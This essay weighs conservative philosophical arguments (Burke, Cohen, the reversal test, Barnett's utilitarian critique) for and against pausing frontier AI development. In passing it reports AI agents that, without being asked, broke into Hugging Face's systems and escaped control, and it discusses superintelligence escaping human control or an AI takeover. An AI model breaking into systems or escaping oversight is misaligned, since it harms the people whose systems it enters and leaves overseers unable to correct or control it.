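A more careful case for calling the state the innovator is that technical progress is itself inherited, and people have lived with it for two centuries. Aschenbrenner, in *Burkean Longtermism*, counts economic growth among the forces that have proved good over long periods, and distrusts radical schemes for steering the distant future. Some opponents of a pause compare it to pausing electricity in 1880, which would have held back most other technologies. They argue that if AI comes to drive most growth, halting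 it would break with the modern world's most successful tradition.

This argument is weaker than it seems, because its supporters also expect AI to raise economic growth about tenfold. An economy that grows 2% a year doubles in about 35 years, but at 20% it doubles in less than four. People have long experience with 2% growth and none with 20%. Someone can welcome such a change, but it is hard to defend as a continuation of the past. Electricity also spread slowly enough for people to learn from fires and electrocutions, none of which threatened everyone at once.

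In *Society Is Not Software*, Littlejohn, who works at the conservative think tank American Compass, describes a senior government adviser who wanted to let AI spread first and pass laws against particular harms as they appeared. The adviser called this the conservative approach. Littlejohn replies that it reverses Burke's view. Breaking something is much easier than putting it back together, so whoever wants a change has to justify it. Littlejohn finds the same rule in Richard Hooker, a sixteenth-century theologian who told the Puritan reformers of the English church that "the burden of proof is on you".

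Hooker also complained that the Puritans wanted to impose their changes on people who had never accepted them. In the AI debate, this complaint applies to both sides. People who use a chatbot have accepted it, but the staff at Hugging Face did not agree to have OpenAI's agents break into their systems. A halt would be imposed on the developers, even if a legislature voted for it. Since each side wants to do something new to people who object, each bears some of the burden of proof and can't escape it by calling the other radical.

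### What carries over

Burke's distrust of untested designs applies well both to frontier AI and to proposals to halt it. Developers can't fully predict what a new model will do, and nobody knows how schools, courts or labor markets would work if machines did most of the thinking. Nobody knows what policing AI research for decades under the superintelligence treaty would do to science, either.

Some of the losses could also be permanent. AI companies practice iterative deployment, which means releasing a model, watching what goes wrong and correcting it in the next one. Littlejohn accepts this for ordinary software but thinks it is arrogant when the product may change how people learn, work and form relationships. If a generation of students never learns to write without help, a company can't fix that by withdrawing a feature or updating the model.

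Planners on both sides probably overrate what they know. Aschenbrenner points out that someone in the Middle Ages who cared about the distant future might have decided to spread fundamentalist Christianity by force. This example should be taken seriously both by supporters of a ban lasting decades, who are also acting on a theory about the distant future, and by executives who expect to remake medicine and most kinds of work within a few years. The executives have consulted fewer people than the French National Assembly did, and their plans are at least as ambitious.

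### A status quo that keeps moving

Burke defended a constitution that would have lasted if reformers had left it alone. The present state of AI would change even if governments did nothing, because companies would go on training stronger models. Oakeshott argued that innovation brings certain loss, but people would suffer that loss whether or not governments acted, so it can't count only against those who want them to act.

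Opponents of a halt can reply that it would preserve less than its supporters imagine. Today's models would remain, and businesses are still working out how to use them. Offices and schools would keep changing for years even if nobody trained another frontier model.

That is a fair point against anyone who hopes to keep the world of 2026, but slow change can still be better than fast change. WORLD's *Let's put AI on pause*, a conservative column from 2023, compares AI to changes in a church or a school, where sensible leaders introduce even urgent reforms gradually so that people can adapt. Littlejohn quotes the economic historian Karl Polanyi, who asked why a trend's eventual victory should prove that slowing it was useless. Polanyi had in mind the Tudor kings, who could not stop landlords from enclosing common land but gave villagers more time to find other work. Littlejohn calls Polanyi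 a great conservative, but Polanyi was a socialist, which supports Compact's point about where conservative instincts can be found.

The AI industry is also too young to contain the kind of wisdom that Burke wanted to protect. He trusted old institutions because many generations had seen their effects and corrected their faults. OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, and both have repeatedly changed their methods, products and safety promises. A reformer who interrupts their work is therefore unlikely to destroy a hidden benefit.

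But a halt may disturb practices older than the AI companies. Scientists have published their results openly for more than three centuries, and people have long been free to work on whatever problems interest them. These practices have the record that Burke looked for. An order that stops a few very large training runs barely affects them, so Burke's argument against it is weak. His argument is strong against the draft treaty, which goes much further and would forbid people to publish or teach certain research.

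Frontier AI also moves too fast for the preference for small steps to work as intended. O'Hara wanted people to evaluate each step rigorously before taking the next, and the adviser Littlejohn heard similarly wanted to learn from experience. But OpenAI went from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra in under three months. Nobody can rigorously assess a model's effects on society in that time, and a law takes longer still.

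Small steps are useful because people can look at the result of each one and turn back. AI companies could argue that they are the true incrementalists, since each model is only a little better than the last, but people can do neither if the next model arrives before the results of the last one are known. Applied to the companies, O'Hara's rule therefore supports a longer wait between models. This conservative argument for pacing supports a halt only if the waits can't be made long enough, or if a single step might be fatal.

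### Undoing a halt and undoing superintelligence

A legislature can repeal a pause, but if a superintelligent system escaped human control, there might be nobody left who could reverse the mistake. This is the best conservative argument for a halt, and it remains good even if escape is fairly unlikely. But it assumes that a pause would be easy to end, which is doubtful for two reasons.

In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, the pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026) argues that AI advances because chips get cheaper over the long run and investors keep putting in more money. That investment depends on momentum, and investors are easily scared off, so a pause would probably bring on an AI winter, when funding dries up, and restarting would be difficult. Wolajacy thinks that never building superintelligence would be worse than accepting a moderate risk of extinction.

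A long pause could plausibly cause an AI winter, but the winter wouldn't necessarily last forever. Funding for AI collapsed in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, and eventually recovered both times. A pause that accidentally lasts fifteen years would do serious harm, especially to people who die of diseases that AI might have cured, but the next generation could still build the technology.

The other reason is political. To enforce a halt, officials would need powers to find out who owns advanced chips and how they are used, and governments don't always give such powers back. In 1842 Robert Peel revived the British income tax for three years. Parliament still has to renew it every year, and always does. A clause that ends the enforcement powers automatically unless they are renewed is therefore worth having, but it offers little protection if renewal becomes routine.

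Conservatives have long feared concentrated power. Burke, in a passage that Aschenbrenner reproduces, praised conflicting interests because they made arbitrary power impracticable "in the few or in the many". This fear leads some people to support restricting AI development and others to oppose it. Companies that controlled a superintelligence could escape every check that voters, courts and competitors now place on them. A state that decided who may own chips would also escape some of those checks, and it would command the police.

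Some conservatives worry mostly about the companies. Blaze Media's *When Bernie Sanders and I agree on AI, America had better pay attention*, written by an advocate of limited government and free markets, argues that the real divide is between citizens and the systems built to control them. Bannon, the former Trump adviser, shared a stage with Sanders in September and said that AI executives should not have a free hand, according to WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026). Both men think AI companies have too much power, but they want the government to take opposite approaches to China. Bannon wanted it to restrict exchanges of chips, technology and knowledge with China and remove Chinese nationals from American laboratories, while Sanders hoped for a treaty.

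In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity, distinguishes between progress in making AI safe, the ability to measure its risks, and the ability to restrain its development when safety requires it. A society can build the ability to restrain development without using it yet. A cautious person who is unsure about a halt has good reason to want this ability, because a danger may appear suddenly. It is also the kind of power that conservatives distrust, so they should care who holds it and how much of it a given halt requires.

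The longer a halt lasts, the broader the powers needed to enforce it, and the longer officials have to get used to them. For a few months, inspectors could probably enforce a halt by watching the largest data centers. Over many years, as training methods improved, officials would have to watch smaller owners and eventually the researchers themselves. Someone who fears both losing control of AI and an overbearing state should therefore be much more willing to accept a short halt than a long one.

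### Protecting what already exists

So far the case for caution has rested on uncertainty, but the philosopher G. A. Cohen made one that doesn't depend on it. *Rescuing conservatism* (Cohen, 2011) defends a bias in favor of keeping valuable things, even if something more valuable could replace them.

The bias has a limit. Bader (2013), in a review of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the book that contains Cohen's essay, says that a new thing should replace an old one only if it is better by more than a certain margin. If a way of life is worth 100 and the margin is 20, Cohen would refuse a replacement worth 110 and accept one worth 130. Someone who wants only the most value would accept both. Cohen admitted that conservatism therefore means giving up some value.

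He gave three grounds for it: people value particular things and not just the amount of good in them, they have personal ties to some things, and they should accept some of the world as given instead of treating everything as material for improvement. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, combines these into an argument about attachment. Losing what one is attached to is painful, and people who never stop looking for something better, such as someone who keeps checking whether a slightly better spouse is available, may be less happy than people who are content.

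Applied to AI, conservative theory gives some weight to the fact that people now write their own books, raise their own children and govern themselves, even if machines could do all of it somewhat better. Supporters of a halt rarely make this argument, because concern for safety sounds more respectable than attachment to how people live now. But many people who dislike the idea of superintelligence would probably still dislike it if somebody proved it safe.

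Cohen's view is weaker as a reason for an actual ban, because it requires a replacement to be better only by a finite margin, and supporters of superintelligence expect enormous benefits. *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (2013) applies the view to the use of medicine to improve healthy people and concludes that it falls short as an objection. Bader points out that Cohen never explains what to do about existing things that are bad, such as diseases. People are also valuable things that already exist, so if AI could keep them alive, a bias toward preserving existing value would count in favor of building it.

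On Bader's reading, Cohen's bias gives no reason to regret losing something if a particular successor will replace it whatever anyone does. Bader finds it unclear what Cohen would say if the replacement is certain but people can choose when it happens. Many supporters of a pause think they face this choice. Before they can use Cohen's principle to decide whether to delay, they need to know whether a halt could prevent superintelligence or only postpone it.

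### Barnett's objection to the usual case for delay

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, approaches the same preference from the other side. He is criticizing effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible and often support delay on what sound like utilitarian grounds. Their usual argument has two steps:

1. Extinction would prevent an enormous number of future lives, while delaying progress by some years would cost comparatively little. Even a small reduction in the risk of extinction is therefore worth a long delay.
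2. Delaying advanced AI would reduce that risk by giving researchers and governments more time.

Barnett objects that the first step works for an asteroid but not obviously for AI. An asteroid might end all complex life, whereas AI systems that killed or displaced humanity could build a civilization of their own. A utilitarian is supposed to count every being with experiences or preferences, whatever it is made of, so on this view much of the future's value might survive. Barnett concludes that people who find this outcome uniquely terrible are mostly relying on an attachment to the human species, which is not a utilitarian reason.

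Barnett doesn't deny that a utilitarian could argue for delay on the grounds that AI systems would have no experiences or would cause great suffering, but he thinks supporters of delay seldom make that argument or provide evidence for it. Critics can reply that he has no evidence for the opposite view either. Nobody knows whether machines can have experiences that matter, and a utilitarian who sees even a modest chance of a future without them has a strong reason to avoid it. Barnett answers that the uncertainty runs both ways, since AI civilization might also turn out better than ours. But we already know that human lives matter, so relying on AI civilization is the more uncertain gamble.

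Barnett's diagnosis is a bigger problem for utilitarians than for conservatives, who can readily admit to being attached to humanity. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, notes that some philosophers, citing Cohen among others, treat humanity itself as one of the existing things that deserve protection. Barnett compares replacement by AI to the replacement of one generation by the next, in which everybody also dies. Burke would answer that society is a partnership between the dead, the living and those not yet born. Parents raise their successors and hand things on to them, and an AI takeover would end that arrangement.

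Barnett also calculates how a pause would affect people alive now, assuming that ten years of delay would cut the chance of extinction from 2% to 1%. About 68 million people would die each year during the pause, for a total of 680 million, or 8.3% of the world's population. If AI could have saved them, the pause would on average lead to far more deaths than it prevented.

The result depends almost entirely on the inputs. If AI could have saved everyone who dies, the pause breaks even when it reduces the risk by 8.3 percentage points. If AI could have saved only a quarter of them, which still seems optimistic for the first ten years, the pause breaks even at about two points. Barnett's argument is therefore good against a long pause that barely improves safety, but much weaker against a one-year pause that improves it noticeably.

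Some opponents of a pause argue that farming would have felt like the end of the world to a tribe of hunter-gatherers, and in a sense it was, yet their descendants are glad it happened. But descendants nearly always approve of whatever produced them, so their approval is poor evidence that the people before them should have agreed. Bader notices a similar difficulty in Cohen's theory, where a replacement, once it exists, gains its own claim to protection as an existing thing.

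### Whether the present deserves the benefit of the doubt

O'Hara's rule relies on the claim that people usually undervalue the present state of society. Psychologists have found a good deal of evidence for a bias toward overvaluing it. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes an experiment in which researchers randomly gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar, then offered a swap. About 90% kept what they had. In a study of Californian electricity customers, 60% of those with very reliable service preferred to keep it, and fewer than 6% wanted the cheaper, less reliable service that other customers had. Of the customers with the less reliable service, 58% preferred to keep theirs.

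O'Hara and the psychologists could both be right. People may overvalue their own mugs and power supplies, while critics with a theory of society underrate its institutions. If so, nobody can tell which mistake people are making without looking at the particular case.

Bostrom and Ord propose a test for excessive attachment to the status quo. If someone thinks that increasing some quantity would be bad but that reducing it would not be good, they should explain why the present amount is best. Few points on a scale are better than the points on both sides of them, so it would be a surprising coincidence if society were already at one.

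The quantity could be the pace of AI. The compute used for the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. Someone who opposes slowing this to fourfold should say whether they would prefer sixfold and, if not, why they think fivefold is about right. The current rate results from how much investors will pay, how many chips factories can make and how much companies fear one another, and nobody chose it for the public's benefit.

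Defenders of the present pace can meet the challenge in several ways. Bostrom and Ord accept that changing course has drawbacks, giving the example of America's failure to adopt the metric system, and that a small likely gain may not justify the risk of a large loss. For AI, the best answer is that going slower would let China catch up and going faster would cause more accidents. This is a real explanation, but it needs evidence about how large the American lead is and how much Chinese companies depend on it.

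A variation sets aside the difficulty of changing course. Suppose a discovery is about to double the pace of AI, and governments introduce a tax on computing that exactly cancels the effect. Years later the discovery stops speeding up progress, and with the tax still in force, AI would advance at half its old pace. Anyone who would keep the tax objects only to the difficulty of slowing AI down, not to slower progress itself, while anyone who would repeal it prefers the old pace. In Bostrom and Ord's example, about brain damage from a poisoned water supply, almost everybody gives the same answer. On AI, people would probably divide much as they do now.

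The test can also count against supporters of a halt. If the quantity is how capable AI is rather than how fast it improves, they are the ones who want to keep the status quo. The nonprofits that sued five companies in November 2026 want to hold each company at its current best model. It is fair to ask why that level is the right one. They can answer that people have some experience with today's models and none with better ones. That is a sensible reason to wait, but it gets weaker if companies can show that a slightly better model is safe.

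So the choice of quantity largely determines who has to justify their position. Bostrom and Ord also concede that the test is less conclusive for very large changes, and both a complete halt and superintelligence are very large changes. Clarke (2016) thinks the test is useful over an even narrower range, and that defenders of the status quo have another way to answer it. For AI, it is mainly useful in disputes over modest changes, where it somewhat challenges people who reject every slowdown but have never asked for a faster pace.

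In *Conservative AI and social inequality*, the sociologist Zajko (2020) attacks the default for a different reason. Zajko complains that in data science, conservatism needs no defense while radical alternatives have to be justified. The people who benefit from present arrangements therefore don't have to defend them. An engineer who builds a more accurate tool for the police seems neutral, even if the tool strengthens a system that treats some people unjustly, while someone who asks whether the system should exist at all seems political.

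Zajko objects that a default hides what society loses by never trying the alternatives, without claiming that conservatism is always harmful or radical change always good. The objection applies quite directly to the insufficiency test, because while people wait for proof that reform has failed, AI companies keep their profits and the public carries much of the risk. But a halt would also protect some existing injustices. It might leave today's largest companies with the best models anyone may own, and it would delay cheap medical advice for people who can't afford a doctor. Zajko's argument is a good reason to count these effects on both sides without favoring either.

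Zajko also disagrees with both Compact and the technology's enthusiasts about how new AI is. In 2020 Zajko thought companies mostly used AI to strengthen existing power relations, despite their talk of disruption. That still describes much of the software that employers, insurers and governments buy, but it is a less accurate description of a system that could escape its owners' control.

### The same premises and different facts

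Two people can therefore accept everything O'Hara says about change and still disagree about a halt. The table sets out how that happens.

| Shared premise | As a reason for a halt | As a reason against one | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be wary of what nobody has tried | Nobody has lived with superintelligence | Nobody has lived with a worldwide ban on a line of research | Whether tests can reveal a dangerous model before it does serious harm |
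| Avoid losses that nobody can repair | People might never regain control of AI | A free country might lose its lead to a dictatorship for good | How likely each loss is, and how long a pause the lead allows |
| Don't let anyone gather too much power | A few companies could control superintelligence | Officials could control who may do research | How much surveillance a halt of a given length needs |
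| Protect what people have inherited | Self-government and human work | Economic growth and free inquiry | How soon AI would displace people, and what it would add to medicine and income |

American politicians mostly disagree about the last column, though they talk as if they disagreed about the first. WKAR reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson, a conservative Republican, rejects a moratorium because he believes China would overtake America. Townhall's *Sen. Bernie Sanders Calls for a Total Pause in All AI Development* (2026) gives the same reason, and adds that AI is a morally neutral tool whose benefits probably outweigh its risks. Littlejohn is far more worried about AI than either, but also thinks anyone who simply stood in its way shouting "stop" would be run over.

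Johnson's belief is well founded for a long American halt, but it is much weaker as an objection to all moratoriums, because a short one could end before the United States lost its lead. Townhall's remark about neutral tools applies to a criminal who uses a chatbot to write a virus, but not to the July attack, in which nobody asked the agents to break into Hugging Face.

Sanders told the Senate that he would "rather be safe than sorry", as Giella (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*. Johnson could say the same about China. The phrase helps only if we already know which mistake is more likely and which would be harder to correct. Sanders has the stronger argument about which would be harder to correct, because people can recover from a delay, and have sometimes recovered from tyranny, but could not recover from extinction. The evidence about which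 is more likely is thinner. The agents that escaped in July caused limited damage, and METR judged that that month's models were probably not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

This is also a way to tell whether someone is reasoning from conservative premises or only borrowing the language. Johnson could name a lead over China that would make a short pause acceptable. Sanders could name the test results that would persuade him to let development resume, although his bill would ban superintelligence permanently, regardless of test results.
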